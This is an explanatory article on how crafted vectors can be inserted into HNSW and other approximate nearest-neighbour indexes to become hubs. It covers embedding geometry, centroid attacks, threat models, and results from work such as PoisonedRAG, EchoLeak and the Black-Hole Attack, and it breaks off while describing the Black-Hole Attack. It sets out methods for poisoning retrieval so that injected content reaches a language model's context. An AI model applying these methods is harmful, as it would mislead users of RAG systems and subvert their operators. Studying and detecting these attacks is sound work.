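# Adversarial insertion into approximate nearest-neighbour indexes, and how to detect crafted vectors

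## What is an HNSW index, and who can insert vectors into it?

A vector index is a data structure for finding the stored items most similar to a query. Search engines, shopping sites and chatbots that look things up use one when matching keywords is not enough. A model first turns each document, image or sound clip into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more, so that similar items get similar lists. It does the same with the query, and the index returns the stored vectors closest to it. Large systems mostly use an approximate nearest-neighbour (ANN) index, which finds most of the closest vectors without comparing the query with every one. Hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW), a widely used ANN index, links the vectors into a layered graph and searches it by repeatedly moving to a neighbour closer to the query.

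Many of these systems accept material from untrusted sources. Someone who can add entries can craft a few that searches return where they do not belong, either for many unrelated queries or for one query or topic. Such an entry is a crafted vector, whether the attacker wrote the numbers directly or wrote a document that the model converted. It may carry spam, a false claim about a company, or instructions for a language model that reads the search results. Crafted vectors are hard to detect partly because legitimate entries also differ widely in how often searches return them.

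### Embeddings and similarity

An embedding is the vector that a model assigns to a text or image. Models learn to produce embeddings by training on pairs of items that belong together, such as a photograph and its caption. Training moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together and pushes the rest apart. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya et al., 2024) describes how models such as CLIP do this for images and text at once, so that a typed phrase can retrieve a picture. Embeddings commonly have between a few hundred and a few thousand dimensions, and a person can seldom interpret a single coordinate.

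Most ANN queries in practice measure closeness by Euclidean distance, cosine similarity or inner product, according to *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points. The inner product, or dot product, multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results, and a larger value means a better match. Cosine similarity is the inner product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them.

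Euclidean distance and cosine similarity rank neighbours in the same order when all vectors have length 1, because the squared distance between two such vectors a and b is 2 − 2 cos(a, b). Many systems therefore scale every vector to length 1 and use whichever measure is faster to compute.

The inner product behaves differently because it depends on vector length. For the query (1, 0), a stored copy of the query scores 1, while (3, 3), which points 45 degrees away, scores 3 and ranks first. According to the manual for RcppHnsw, an R package for HNSW, an item may not be its own nearest neighbour under inner product, even in an exact search. An attacker who controls a vector's length can exploit this. FINOS, an open-source foundation for financial firms, includes vectors of extreme magnitude in its threat catalogue, *CCC Managed Vector Store Threats*, as inputs that distort similarity scores,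 along with zero-length vectors under cosine similarity and entries that are not valid numbers. The choice of measure also seems to matter when attackers can only write text. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) reports attacks on nine embedding models, in which those built for the inner product were more vulnerable than those built for cosine similarity, but the models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

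### From exact search to approximate search

Top-k retrieval means scoring stored vectors against the query, sorting them, and returning the k best, often five or ten. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) uses the results to help a language model answer a question. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) divides this process into two steps. In retrieval, the system embeds the question and fetches the k passages with the highest similarity scores. In generation, it places those passages in the model's context with the question, and the model writes an answer from them. The basic design does not check where a passage came from, so a crafted entry that ranks in the top k is included in the model's context.

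Exact search, also called flat or brute-force search, compares the query with every stored vector, so the time it takes grows in proportion to the size of the collection. In *Poisoning the Neighborhood*, Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026) timed exact search and HNSW on 500,000 documents. Exact search took an average of 70.5 milliseconds per query, and HNSW took 0.7 milliseconds. ANN indexes achieve this speedup of about a hundred times by accepting some errors. The usual measure of those errors is recall, the share of the true k nearest neighbours that the index returns. An index that finds nine of the true ten has a recall of 0.9 for that query.

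ANN indexes include hashing schemes, inverted files and graphs. An inverted-file (IVF) index groups the stored vectors into clusters and keeps a list of each cluster's members. A search then scans only the lists whose cluster centres are nearest to the query.

Zhou and colleagues judge that graph indexes offer the best trade-off between speed and recall. HNSW is the graph index that most commercial products mention by name. Chen and colleagues list Azure AI Search, Amazon OpenSearch Service, Elasticsearch and MongoDB Vector Search among the systems that use it.

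### How HNSW searches

*Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search* (Malkov and Yashunin, 2016) introduced the HNSW algorithm. Each stored vector is a node linked to a limited number of nearby nodes. The bottom layer, layer 0, contains all the nodes. Each higher layer contains a random sample of the nodes in the layer below, so its links span longer distances.

The algorithm chooses a new node's top layer at random. It draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, computes −ln(u) / ln(M), where M is the number of links a new node makes, and rounds the result down. A node therefore reaches layer l or above with probability M^−l. With M = 16 and a million vectors, the expected counts are about 62,500 nodes in layer 1, 3,900 in layer 2, 240 in layer 3 and 15 in layer 4. Someone inserting vectors can't influence any single draw, but can get more draws by inserting more vectors.

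A search starts at a fixed entry point in the top layer. It measures the distance from the query to each of the current node's neighbours, moves to the closest one, and repeats this until no neighbour is closer to the query than the current node. Then it drops one layer and continues from the same node, using that layer's shorter links. This greedy descent brings the search to roughly the right region by the time it reaches layer 0.

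On layer 0 the search is more thorough, because a purely greedy walk can end at a node that is closer to the query than all its neighbours but not the closest overall. The algorithm keeps a list of up to ef_search of the closest nodes found so far, and a queue of nodes whose neighbours it has yet to examine. It repeatedly takes the nearest node from the queue and measures the distance from the query to each of that node's unvisited neighbours. A neighbour joins both the list and the queue if the list has room or if the neighbour is closer to the query than the farthest entry, which it then replaces on the list. The search stops when the nearest node left in the queue is farther from the query than the farthest entry on the list, and it returns the k closest entries.

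Raising ef_search makes the search visit more of the graph, which improves recall and takes longer. Malkov and Yashunin argue that the total computation for a search grows only with the logarithm of the number of stored vectors. They support this with simulations in four and eight dimensions but leave open whether the argument holds for high-dimensional data, which includes text embeddings.

A vector that the walk never visits cannot appear in the results, however close it is to the query. FINOS treats this as a separate threat, in which an attacker might position vectors so that the approximate search includes or omits them where an exact search would rank them differently.

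### How HNSW inserts a vector

Inserting a vector is mostly a search for its neighbours. The algorithm randomly picks the new node's top layer and descends greedily from the entry point to the layer just above it. From the new node's top layer down, it runs the wider search in each layer, with a list of size ef_construction. It chooses up to M neighbours from that list and links the new node to them in both directions. If the new node's top layer is higher than that of every existing node, the new node becomes the entry point.

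Linking back to a new node can push an older node over its limit on links. Malkov and Yashunin recommend a limit of 2M on layer 0, and implementations usually allow M on the layers above. When a node exceeds its limit, the algorithm reselects that node's neighbours and drops the surplus links. Any insertion can therefore change the links of existing entries, which is one reason an untrusted contributor can affect a graph index in ways they couldn't affect a plain list of vectors.

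Malkov and Yashunin designed the index to accept vectors one at a time, even as the kind of data changes, so it needs no rebuilding as it grows. They give 5 to 48 as a reasonable range for M and advise setting ef_construction high enough that searches during construction reach a recall of about 0.95. With ef_construction at 100, a 40-core server built an index of 10 million image-feature vectors in three minutes. Comments in hnswlib, their own implementation, recommend more links (an M of 48 to 64) for data that vary along many independent directions, but *The Impacts of Data, Ordering, and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Recall* (2024) notes that research does not appear to have quantified the relationship.

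### Choosing neighbours

To choose M neighbours for a new node, HNSW goes through the candidates from nearest to farthest and keeps a candidate only if it is closer to the new node than to every neighbour already kept. On real image features, using this rule instead of taking the M nearest candidates improved search speed more than the layers did. *Down with the Hierarchy* (2024), which traces the rule to work by Arya and Mount in 1993, disputes the need for layers altogether. *A Comprehensive Survey and Experimental Comparison of Graph-Based Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2021) writes the rule as a condition in which a candidate m becomes a neighbour of a new node p only if δ(m, n) > δ(m, p) for each neighbour n kept so far, where δ is the distance. The survey also proves that NSG, another graph index, selects neighbours by an equivalent rule, so the rule's consequences are not limited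 to HNSW.

Suppose the new node lies at (0, 0) and the search has returned three candidates.

| Candidate | Distance to the new node | Distance to A | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at (1, 0) | 1.00 | – | kept |
| B, at (1.1, 0.1) | 1.10 | 0.14 | dropped |
| C, at (−1.5, 0) | 1.50 | 2.50 | kept |

B is nearer to the new node than C is, but B is much closer to A than to the new node, so a link to B would add little because a search can reach B through A. The algorithm links the new node to C instead, because C lies in the opposite direction. If it had taken the two nearest candidates, both links would have pointed the same way. Malkov and Yashunin found that with that simpler method, searches got stuck at the edges of clusters and recall stayed low on strongly clustered data.

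If fifty vectors replace B, all very close to A, each is closer to A than to the new node, so the new node still links only to A. A tight group of near-duplicates therefore gets about one link from any outside node, however many members it has, although different outside nodes may link to different members. The members also link to one another, so a search that reaches one can still find others. They are all nearly the same distance from the query, so if one is added to the list, its neighbours in the group probably will be too, while there is room.

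Links leading out of the group are affected more. If a node has an exact copy already in the index, that copy is its nearest candidate, so the node keeps it. Every other candidate is then exactly as far from the copy as from the node itself, so it fails the condition and is dropped, leaving the node with a single link to its own copy. Malkov and Yashunin provide an optional setting that refills empty places with the nearest discarded candidates, but in a large group of copies those are more copies. Implementations also differ in how they handle ties. *Better support for multiple duplicates vectors in the index*, an open task in MariaDB's tracker, reports that HNSW tends to cross-link identical or nearly identical vectors, and that a group of more than 2M of them ends up with no links to the rest of the graph.

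The same rule can make a vector unreachable even if it has no duplicates. nitirajrathore, a contributor to the search library Lucene, described a node *a* whose nearest candidate is *b*, with all the other candidates closer to *b* than to *a*. Node *a* then gets only one link, to *b*. If *b* later reaches its cap and drops its link back to *a*, no path leads to *a*, and searches cannot return it. This can happen to a legitimate document or a crafted one. How much these effects help or hinder real attacks is an experimental question for later sections, but an attack does not require a flaw in the graph. If a crafted vector is the nearest neighbour of many queries, exact search would return it too.

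### Who can add entries

HNSW itself does not restrict which vectors can be inserted. Who can access the index depends on the system around it. Attackers differ in what they can write, what they can read, and how much they need to know about the embedding model.

| Access | What the attacker controls | Knowledge of the embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| Writing documents that the system will index | Text, images or audio; the model computes the vector | Helpful, but some attacks do without it |
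| Writing raw vectors | The vector itself and the content attached to it | Needed, unless the attacker can also read stored vectors |
| Publishing a pre-embedded dataset | Vectors and content that others will import | Not needed |
| Exporting stored vectors | Nothing by itself; it shows where to place an entry | Not needed |

The easiest access for an attacker to get is the ability to write documents. Zou and colleagues point to edited Wikipedia pages, fake news, malicious websites and insiders who add to a company's private collection. They cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Sites that host users' posts or product listings accept uploads by design. *EchoLeak*, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, needed only one long e-mail from outside, which repeated its instructions under headings on many different topics. *The Anatomy of a Prompt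 Injection* (2026) explains that this made Copilot more likely to retrieve the message whatever the user asked about.

Someone who writes a document cannot choose its vector freely, because the vector must be one that the model produces for some actual text or image. With text, changing even one word makes the embedding jump. Changing pixels or sound samples gives far finer control over the embedding. Zhang and colleagues alter an image or audio clip so slightly that it keeps its meaning for a person, while its embedding moves towards the average of many query embeddings.

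Knowing the model makes this steering much easier. Ben-Tov and Sharif assume an attacker who has the model's weights but cannot change them or see the stored documents. They justify this assumption by pointing out that open models are popular, and that seven of the ten best-performing retrieval models were open when they wrote. Zhang and colleagues also test attackers without the weights, who either prepare the image on other, public models and hope that the effect carries over, or send up to 100,000 queries to the target's embedding service and adjust the image based on the responses. One of Zou and colleagues' attacks requires neither the weights nor any queries to the retriever. Chen and colleagues assume only that the attacker knows the target uses HNSW and can practise on a substitute model.

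Some databases accept raw vectors through their ingestion endpoints. An attacker can then choose any point in the space, including points that no document would produce, and attach any text to it. FINOS's *Embedding-store poisoning degrades retrieved context* adds that such tampering is hard to see because the data is dense and numerical. In one version of the Black-Hole Attack, described in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the attacker gathers queries from public datasets, embeds them with the same model as the target, and places crafted vectors near the centres of the resulting clusters. This version requires access to the model but not to the stored vectors.

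An attacker who can export some or all of the stored vectors doesn't need a model, because the export shows where the data lie. The attacker still needs a way to insert vectors, but having both kinds of access is plausible. *VectorSmuggle* (2026), which studies how insiders could leak documents through embeddings, mainly considers an engineer who can submit documents to the pipeline normally and can also read the vector store's backups. It also considers an outsider with stolen database credentials, such as an exposed API key.

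An attacker can also insert vectors without contacting the target, by publishing a dataset. Repositories such as Hugging Face offer collections of text with precomputed embeddings. An attacker can download one, work out its cluster centres, add crafted vectors and upload the altered copy. Anyone who imports that copy unwittingly inserts the crafted vectors into their own index. The attacker doesn't need to run the embedding model, because anyone who searches the collection must embed queries with the model that produced it. Li and colleagues tried this on three public collections, each embedded with a different model.

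Researchers disagree about which of these attackers to plan for. Chen and colleagues object that an attacker who can only write natural-language documents cannot inject vectors directly. The objection holds if a system computes all its embeddings from text and guards its write access, in which case the document author is the attacker to plan for, but not if the system imports ready-made embeddings. Other threats don't require insertion. An attacker may have tampered with the embedding model during training, or the company hosting the index may return false results, a problem that Zhou and colleagues address with cryptographic proofs.

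Attackers also differ, independently of the factors above, in how much they know about the queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif distinguish attackers who know the exact queries they want to capture, attackers who know only the subject, such as a particular public figure, and attackers who target all queries but have at most a sample of them. They regard knowing the subject as the realistic case, because someone spreading a rumour about a politician wants to reach people who ask about that politician but cannot predict their wording.

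### Measuring an attack

Retrieval success rate is the share of queries for which at least one crafted entry appears in the top k results. Malicious occupancy, written MO@k, is the average share of the top k results that are crafted entries. The table shows two hypothetical attacks on a system that returns five results, each tested on the same four queries, with the number of crafted entries among the five results.

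| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 | Retrieval success rate | MO@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack X | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 30% |
| Attack Y | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 30% |

Both attacks take 6 of the 20 places. X fills every place for one query but leaves half the queries untouched, while Y reaches every query but always leaves some legitimate passages in the results. Occupancy can never exceed the success rate, and a single crafted entry can never raise MO@10 above 10%, even if every search returns it. A longer result list also gives a crafted entry more chances to count as a success.

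Papers use conflicting names for these quantities. Li and colleagues call the retrieval success rate "attack success rate", or ASR. Zou and colleagues use the same term for the share of target questions to which the language model gives the attacker's chosen answer. This is a stricter test, because a model can be given a crafted passage and still answer correctly. Chen and colleagues also distinguish retrieval success from attack success. Ben-Tov and Sharif call the retrieval success rate "appeared@k". Li and colleagues also use FPR for "first poisoned rank", the position of the highest-placed crafted entry, where a low number means a strong attack. In work on detection, FPR normally means the false-positive rate, the share of legitimate entries that a detector flags. Recall also has two senses. For an ANN index it measures agreement with exact search, but Zhang and colleagues use it for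 the share of relevant items that a search returns, so an index can match exact search perfectly and still return few of the relevant items.

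## Why can one vector be the nearest neighbour of many queries?

A crafted vector can be returned for many unrelated queries only if it is close to all of them. Embedding spaces contain regions where this is possible, and some legitimate entries lie near those regions by chance.

### Natural hubs

The k-occurrence of a stored vector is the number of queries in a given set that have it among their k nearest neighbours. Each query fills k places, so the average k-occurrence is k times the number of queries divided by the number of stored vectors. A hub is a vector whose k-occurrence is far above that average. Hubs fill places that would otherwise go to other vectors, and some of those vectors appear in no query's results.

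Current models still produce hubs. *MINER* (2026) reports a test of the image-text model SigLIP 2 with 8,231 queries and 3,248 images. The average image appeared in about 25 top-ten lists, the most frequent one appeared in 212, and 1.6% of the images appeared in none. In a collection of 5,000 images searched with 25,000 captions, Zhang and colleagues found a natural hub that was the top result for 102 captions, against an average of five. Text retrieval can be far more uneven. *HypRAG* (2026) ran 6,980 queries against 100,000 web passages, and with one way of computing the embeddings, 97.45% of the passages never reached a top-ten list. About 30% would have been left out even if no passage had appeared twice, because the lists had only 69,800 places in total.

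*Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) showed how hubs depend on dimension. They drew 10,000 random points and counted how often each point was among the five nearest neighbours of the others by Euclidean distance. They then measured the skewness of these counts, called k-occurrences, which is the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and large when a few vectors have very high counts.

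| Dimensions | Skewness, uniform data | Skewness, Gaussian data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 1.54 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 5.45 | 19.21 |

Across 50 real datasets, skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of coordinates and 0.80 with intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent directions the data vary in. Radovanović and colleagues also shuffled each coordinate's values among the points, which preserves the coordinate's distribution but destroys the dependencies between coordinates, raising the intrinsic dimension. In one dataset with 216 coordinates, shuffling raised the skewness from 0.8 to 5.5.

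In high-dimensional data, hubs also tend to lie near the mean of the data or of a cluster. In the Gaussian data, the rank correlation between a point's k-occurrence and its distance from the mean was −0.05 in three dimensions and −0.88 in twenty. Real data usually form clusters, and there the distance to the nearest cluster's mean usually predicted k-occurrence better than the distance to the overall mean.

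High dimension alone does not create hubs. The data must also have a centre, and high dimension increases the advantage of being near it. Radovanović and colleagues found no hubs when they compared Gaussian data by cosine similarity, because the points then spread evenly in all directions and none is more central than another. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) relays the objection that the real cause is steep changes in density, such as those at the boundary of the data, rather than high dimension.

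### Why the centre is close to everything

If the queries average to the origin, the expected squared distance from a query to a stored vector y is ‖y‖² plus a constant, where ‖y‖ is the length of y. Vectors nearer the centre are therefore closer to queries on average. *Ridge Regression, Hubness, and Zero-Shot Learning* (2015) uses this argument to explain hubs. The argument holds in any dimension, but Radovanović and colleagues proved that the advantage of being near the centre grows with dimension, by comparing points at a fixed number of standard deviations from the typical distance to the centre.

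The simplest case is an isotropic Gaussian, in which each of the d coordinates is an independent standard normal variable. A vector's squared distance from the centre is the sum of d squared coordinates, each with mean 1, so it averages d. The difference between two vectors has variance 2 in each coordinate, so the squared distance between them averages 2d.

In 768 dimensions, the squared distance from a vector to the centre is about 768, with a standard deviation of 39. The squared distance between two vectors is about 1,536, with a standard deviation of 78. Even a pair five standard deviations closer than average would have a squared distance of about 1,140, and fewer than one pair in three million is that close. A typical vector is therefore closer to the centre than to almost any other stored vector. Almost no vectors lie near the centre, because a vector there would need hundreds of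 unusually small coordinates at once.

Natural hubs are only somewhat nearer the centre than other vectors, but an attacker who writes raw vectors can place one in the empty region around the centre. Li and colleagues found almost no vectors near the overall centroid, or near the centroids of individual clusters, in embeddings of the HotpotQA question-answering collection.

As the dimension d grows, a stored vector quickly becomes less likely to be closer to a query than the centre is. A stored vector y is closer to a query x when x lies beyond the plane halfway between the centre and y, which means that the component of x in the direction of y exceeds half the length of y. This component has a standard normal distribution and y has length about √d, so the threshold is about √d/2 standard deviations. Allowing for variation in the length of y, the exact probability is that of a t-distributed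 variable with d degrees of freedom exceeding √d/2.

| Dimensions | √d/2 | Probability that a given stored vector is closer than the centre | Expected number among a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 22.5% | 225,000 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 1.8% | 18,000 |
| 100 | 5.0 | about 1 in 800,000 | 1.2 |
| 128 | 5.7 | about 1 in 20 million | 0.05 |
| 768 | 13.9 | below 10^−38 | effectively 0 |

### The centrality theorem

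Real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others. Li and colleagues allow for this in a theorem about n vectors drawn from a Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, which records the variance in every direction. The theorem uses these quantities:

- m₁ = tr(Σ), the total variance over all directions.
- m₂ = tr(Σ²), which, for a given total, is larger when a few directions hold most of the variance.
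- L, the variance in the direction where it is largest.
- The effective dimension, d_eff = m₁²/m₂. It equals d if all directions vary equally and falls towards 1 as one direction dominates.
- The effective rank, r = m₁/L, which is small when the leading direction is dominant.
- δ, the acceptable probability of failure, with t₁ = ln(2/δ) and t₂ = ln(2(n − 1)/δ).

The theorem concerns the centroid c and any one stored vector x. If

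2(m₁ − 2√(m₂t₂)) > (1 − 1/n)(m₁ + 2√(m₂t₁) + 2Lt₁),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, c is closer to x than every other stored vector is.

The proof has three steps and relies on a standard bound on how far a sum of squared Gaussian variables deviates from its mean.

1. The difference x − c is Gaussian with covariance (1 − 1/n)Σ. The bound shows that its squared length stays below the right-hand side of the condition, except with probability δ/2.
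2. The difference between x and any other stored vector has covariance 2Σ. The bound gives a lower limit for its squared length, which is the left-hand side. Adding up the failure probabilities for all n − 1 other vectors again gives at most δ/2, which is why n appears in t₂.
3. If the lower limit in step 2 exceeds the upper limit in step 1, the centroid must be the nearest, except with probability at most δ.

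When the covariance is the identity matrix, m₁ and m₂ both equal d, and L equals 1. For a million vectors and δ = 0.01, t₁ is about 5.3 and t₂ is about 19.1.

| Dimensions | Left side | Right side | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1,051 | 906 | holds |
| 128 | 58 | 191 | fails |

The condition starts to hold at about 510 dimensions. It is sufficient but not necessary, so the centre can still be harmful at 128 dimensions, where the condition fails. By the halfway-plane calculation, an average of only 0.05 in a million stored vectors are closer to a given vector than the centre is in 128 dimensions, so the centre is still the nearest neighbour of at least 95% of the stored vectors. The theorem is looser because it bounds the two distances separately, even though a vector far from the centre is usually far from the other vectors too.

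Real embeddings also have an effective dimension well below their number of coordinates. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) kept only the first 32 of the 3,584 coordinates in gte-Qwen2's vectors, and the model's classification score stayed at 87.2. *The Price of Meaning*, by Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), puts the effective dimension of BGE-large, which has 1,024 coordinates, at about 158, using the same formula as Li and colleagues. The same group's *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) reports about 16 for the same model and formula. *The Price of Meaning* attributes the lower figure to a calculation on vectors already projected onto fewer dimensions, and adds a third estimate of about 10.6 from a method based on small neighbourhoods.

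Even the highest of these figures is too low for the theorem to apply to a large collection. Dividing the condition by m₁ shows that d_eff must exceed 16t₂, which is at least 232 for a million vectors, whatever failure probability one accepts. The halfway-plane argument carries over to uneven variance, with a threshold of roughly √d_eff/2 standard deviations. At an effective dimension of 158, the threshold is 6.3, which almost no stored vector would exceed. At 16 it is 2, which a few per cent would exceed, so the overall centre would rarely be a query's nearest neighbour. The theory explains why centrality matters, but one has to measure how much it matters for a given model.

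### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity ignores length, so the relevant centre is a direction. Li and colleagues scale every vector to length 1, average the results to get c̃, and rescale c̃ to length 1 to get the hub direction h. If a stored vector x has cosine η with h, its average cosine with all the stored vectors is ‖c̃‖η. Since ‖c̃‖ is less than 1, x is more similar to h than it is, on average, to the stored vectors whenever η is positive. The difference, (1 − ‖c̃‖)η, is the centrality gap.

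Even if h is closer to x than the stored vectors are on average, a few of them may still be closer than h. Li and colleagues estimate how many by treating the cosines between x and the stored vectors as Gaussian. The number falls exponentially with the effective rank and the square of the gap, and rises in proportion to n. If the effective rank is large enough relative to ln(n), h is the nearest neighbour of nearly all the stored vectors. Because the Gaussian assumption is an approximation, this argument is less rigorous than the Euclidean proof.

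The gap also explains why Gaussian data centred on the origin have no hubs under cosine similarity. Their directions cancel out, so c̃ is close to zero and h is no closer to most vectors than any other direction is. Text embeddings tend to share a direction. On HotpotQA, Li and colleagues measured gaps of 0.23 for BGE and 0.24 for Contriever and GTE. The average of η over the stored vectors is ‖c̃‖, so the average gap is (1 − ‖c̃‖)‖c̃‖, which cannot exceed 0.25. If the reported gaps are such averages, all three models are close to the maximum.

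### One centre or many

Li and colleagues also measured how often a centroid is the nearest neighbour, without assuming a Gaussian distribution. They embedded collections of 100 to 100,000 HotpotQA documents with three BGE models, which produce vectors of 384, 768 and 1,024 dimensions. For each collection, they calculated the hubness probability, the share of vectors closer to the centroid than to any other stored vector.

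For a single overall centroid, the probability was high in small collections and fell as they grew. One reason is that each added vector could be closer to the query than the centroid is, although the theorem suggests that this effect grows only with the logarithm of n. Clustering matters more, because the centroid of a collection that covers medicine, football and tax law lies somewhere between the three, and a question about football is closer to football documents than to the centroid. As the collection grows, more queries have a close match of this kind.

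*Localized Centering* (Hara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2015) found the same shift in natural hubs, using artificial data that imitated word counts in documents. With 2,000 vectors in 4,000 dimensions, k-occurrence correlated at 0.76 with similarity to the overall centroid. With 10,000 vectors in 500 dimensions, that correlation was 0.18, but k-occurrence correlated at 0.77 with similarity to the average of a vector's 20 nearest neighbours. Subtracting the overall centroid, a remedy that Suzuki, Hara and colleagues had proposed, removed the hubs from the 2,000-vector collection but not from the 10,000-vector one.

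The centres of small clusters do not weaken as the collection grows. When Li and colleagues divided each collection into clusters of about 100 vectors, the hubness probability stayed above 0.84 for Euclidean distance and above 0.74 for cosine at every collection size. Each centroid competes mainly with the vectors in its own cluster, and their number does not increase with the size of the collection. Queries that were not in the collection showed a similar pattern.

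Simulations with artificial Gaussian data separated the two influences. The probability that the centroid was the nearest neighbour rose from nearly 0 in 10 dimensions to 1 in 1,000 dimensions. This probability fell as the collection grew when all the data formed one cluster, but not when each cluster had 100 points.

The clusters need not be distinct, because a centroid is close to the vectors it averages whether or not another cluster overlaps them. The silhouette score, which is near 1 for well-separated clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones, averaged only about 0.06 on the three text collections that Li and colleagues examined. Dense regions offer some protection, because a query there has more legitimate documents close enough to outrank the centroid.

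Covering many clusters requires more insertions. Inserting one vector for every cluster of 100 adds 1% to the collection, or 10,000 vectors to a collection of a million. When Li and colleagues inserted about 1%, they filled roughly 30% of top-ten places using a single global centre and roughly 80% using cluster centres.

### Older kinds of vectors

The effect is weaker on vectors that do not come from current text models. Li and colleagues repeated the attack on three standard test collections, each containing a million vectors computed from hand-designed image features or by earlier neural networks.

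| Collection | Dimensions | Malicious occupancy (MO@10) | Retrieval success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT1M | 128 | 18.1% | 29.1% |
| DEEP1M | 96 | 11.0% | 18.3% |
| SPACEV1M | 100 | 26.1% | 41.0% |

For text embeddings in collections of comparable size, they give an occupancy of 60% to 80%. Low dimension probably explains part of the difference, but the number of coordinates is a poor guide by itself. SPACEV1M has fewer coordinates than SIFT1M but was more vulnerable, and an isotropic Gaussian with 128 dimensions would have a very strong centre. These collections also differ from text embeddings in how their vectors are distributed, and the experiment does not separate the effect of this difference from that of dimension.

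### Vector length

In searches by raw inner product, a vector's length gives it an advantage, but being near the centre does not. Doubling a vector's length doubles its score for every query. A vector at the centroid gets only an average score, because its inner product with a query is the average of that query's inner products with all the stored vectors.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2019) measured this bias in legitimate data in *Understanding and Improving Proximity Graph based Maximum Inner Product Search*. They ran 1,000 queries with exact search on each of four collections of music, word and image data, which held between 137,000 and 5 million vectors. The longest 5% of vectors made up between 87.5% and 100% of the top-ten results.

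These vectors did not have to be much longer than the rest. In the music collection, the vector at the 95th percentile was only 1.16 times as long as the median, yet the longest 5% took 89.5% of the places. Liu and colleagues calculated that, for two random vectors whose lengths differ by that ratio, the longer one has the larger inner product only 56% of the time when both inner products are positive. But to come first, a vector of modest length must have a larger inner product than every longer vector, which becomes less likely as the number of longer vectors grows. When Liu and colleagues sampled fewer vectors from one of the image collections, keeping the distribution of lengths the same, the bias became weaker.

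An attacker who controls a vector's length can create much larger differences than these natural ones. Suppose that legitimate vectors and the query have length 1, and that the best match has a cosine of 0.8 with the query. A crafted vector with a cosine of 0.5 outranks that match once its length exceeds 1.6. Extra length lowers the crafted vector's score for queries with which it has a negative inner product. But if a model's embeddings share a common direction, a long vector in that direction has a positive inner product with most queries.

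Scaling every vector to length 1 before indexing removes the advantage of longer vectors but does not change which directions are central. Length mainly helps attackers who can write raw vectors to the index.

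## How much of retrieval have crafted entries captured?

In experiments, crafted entries have become far stronger hubs than any natural ones. One altered image was the top result for about 85% of 25,000 captions. Other attacks reached only a few per cent of queries. The share captured depends mainly on how many entries the attacker inserts, what the attacker knows about the model and the queries, and how varied those queries are.

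### Images and sounds altered to become hubs

Zhang and colleagues adjust an ordinary image or audio clip in small steps, limiting the change to each pixel or sound sample, until its embedding is close to the average embedding of 100 sample queries.

The test used 5,000 photographs, 25,000 captions as queries, and ImageBind, a model that embeds images, text and sound in one space. Over 100 trials, the altered image was the top result for an average of 21,136 captions, against 102 for the strongest natural hub. It reached the top ten for 99% of captions. Because a single entry takes only one place in each list, the share of relevant photographs in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%, but the share ranked first fell from 48.4% to 10.9%.

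The attack works so well partly because images and text occupy different parts of the embedding space. In ImageBind, a photograph and its correct caption have an average cosine similarity of only 0.311. The altered image averaged 0.392 with the captions, so it matched a typical caption better than that caption's own photograph did. The attack had to aim at the average of the caption vectors. When Zhang and colleagues aimed instead at the most central of the 100 actual captions, the altered image came first for only 11.8% of captions. This fits the earlier finding that real vectors seldom lie near the centre.

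Such a hub captures fewer queries when the search stays within one medium. When bird photographs served as queries for a gallery of 200 other bird photographs, the altered image came first for 5.5% of queries. It reached the top ten for 87.7%, but this is a lenient test because ten results are a twentieth of the gallery. By contrast, in a search of 816 sound clips by caption, an altered clip came first for 52.2% of queries.

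The attack also weakens when the attacker knows less. The table shows results for the photograph collection.

| What the attacker has | Captions for which the altered image came first |
|---|---|
| The model and 100 of the real captions | 85.1% |
| The model and captions of video clips | 35.8% |
| The model and captions of sound recordings | 10.6% |
| The model and descriptions of birds | 4.8% |
| Real captions and three other models, one with nearly the same image encoder | 76.9% |
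| Real captions and 100,000 queries to the embedding service | 0.7% |

The 76.9% in the fifth row depends on that shared encoder. The altered image came first for at most 0.2% of captions against two models that were not closely related to any of the attacker's three. Zhang and colleagues argue that this limitation protects few real systems, because most rely on a small number of well-known encoders that an attacker could guess.

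### Hubs for one topic

An attacker may prefer an entry that appears only for queries about a chosen subject. Zhang and colleagues made such hubs by averaging either the captions that contained a given word or the captions in one of 1,000 clusters. The word-based hubs came first for 28.6% of their target captions and reached the top ten for 61.7%, and they almost never appeared for other captions. The cluster-based hubs came first for every target caption, but also for 8.6% of unrelated ones.

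These hubs had an advantage because Zhang and colleagues built them from the same captions they tested them on. When they built the hubs from captions in other collections instead, cluster-based hubs still ranked first for 72% to 97% of the target captions, depending on the collection. Shared meaning therefore seems to matter more than a shared word. Captions that mention "car" can describe very different scenes, so their average is not especially close to any of them.

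### Vectors written directly into the index

An attacker who can write raw vectors can place them near the centre directly, without crafting a file whose embedding lands there. In the Black-Hole Attack, by Li and colleagues, the attacker inserts several vectors around each cluster's centroid, differing only by small random amounts, and attaches the chosen content to them.

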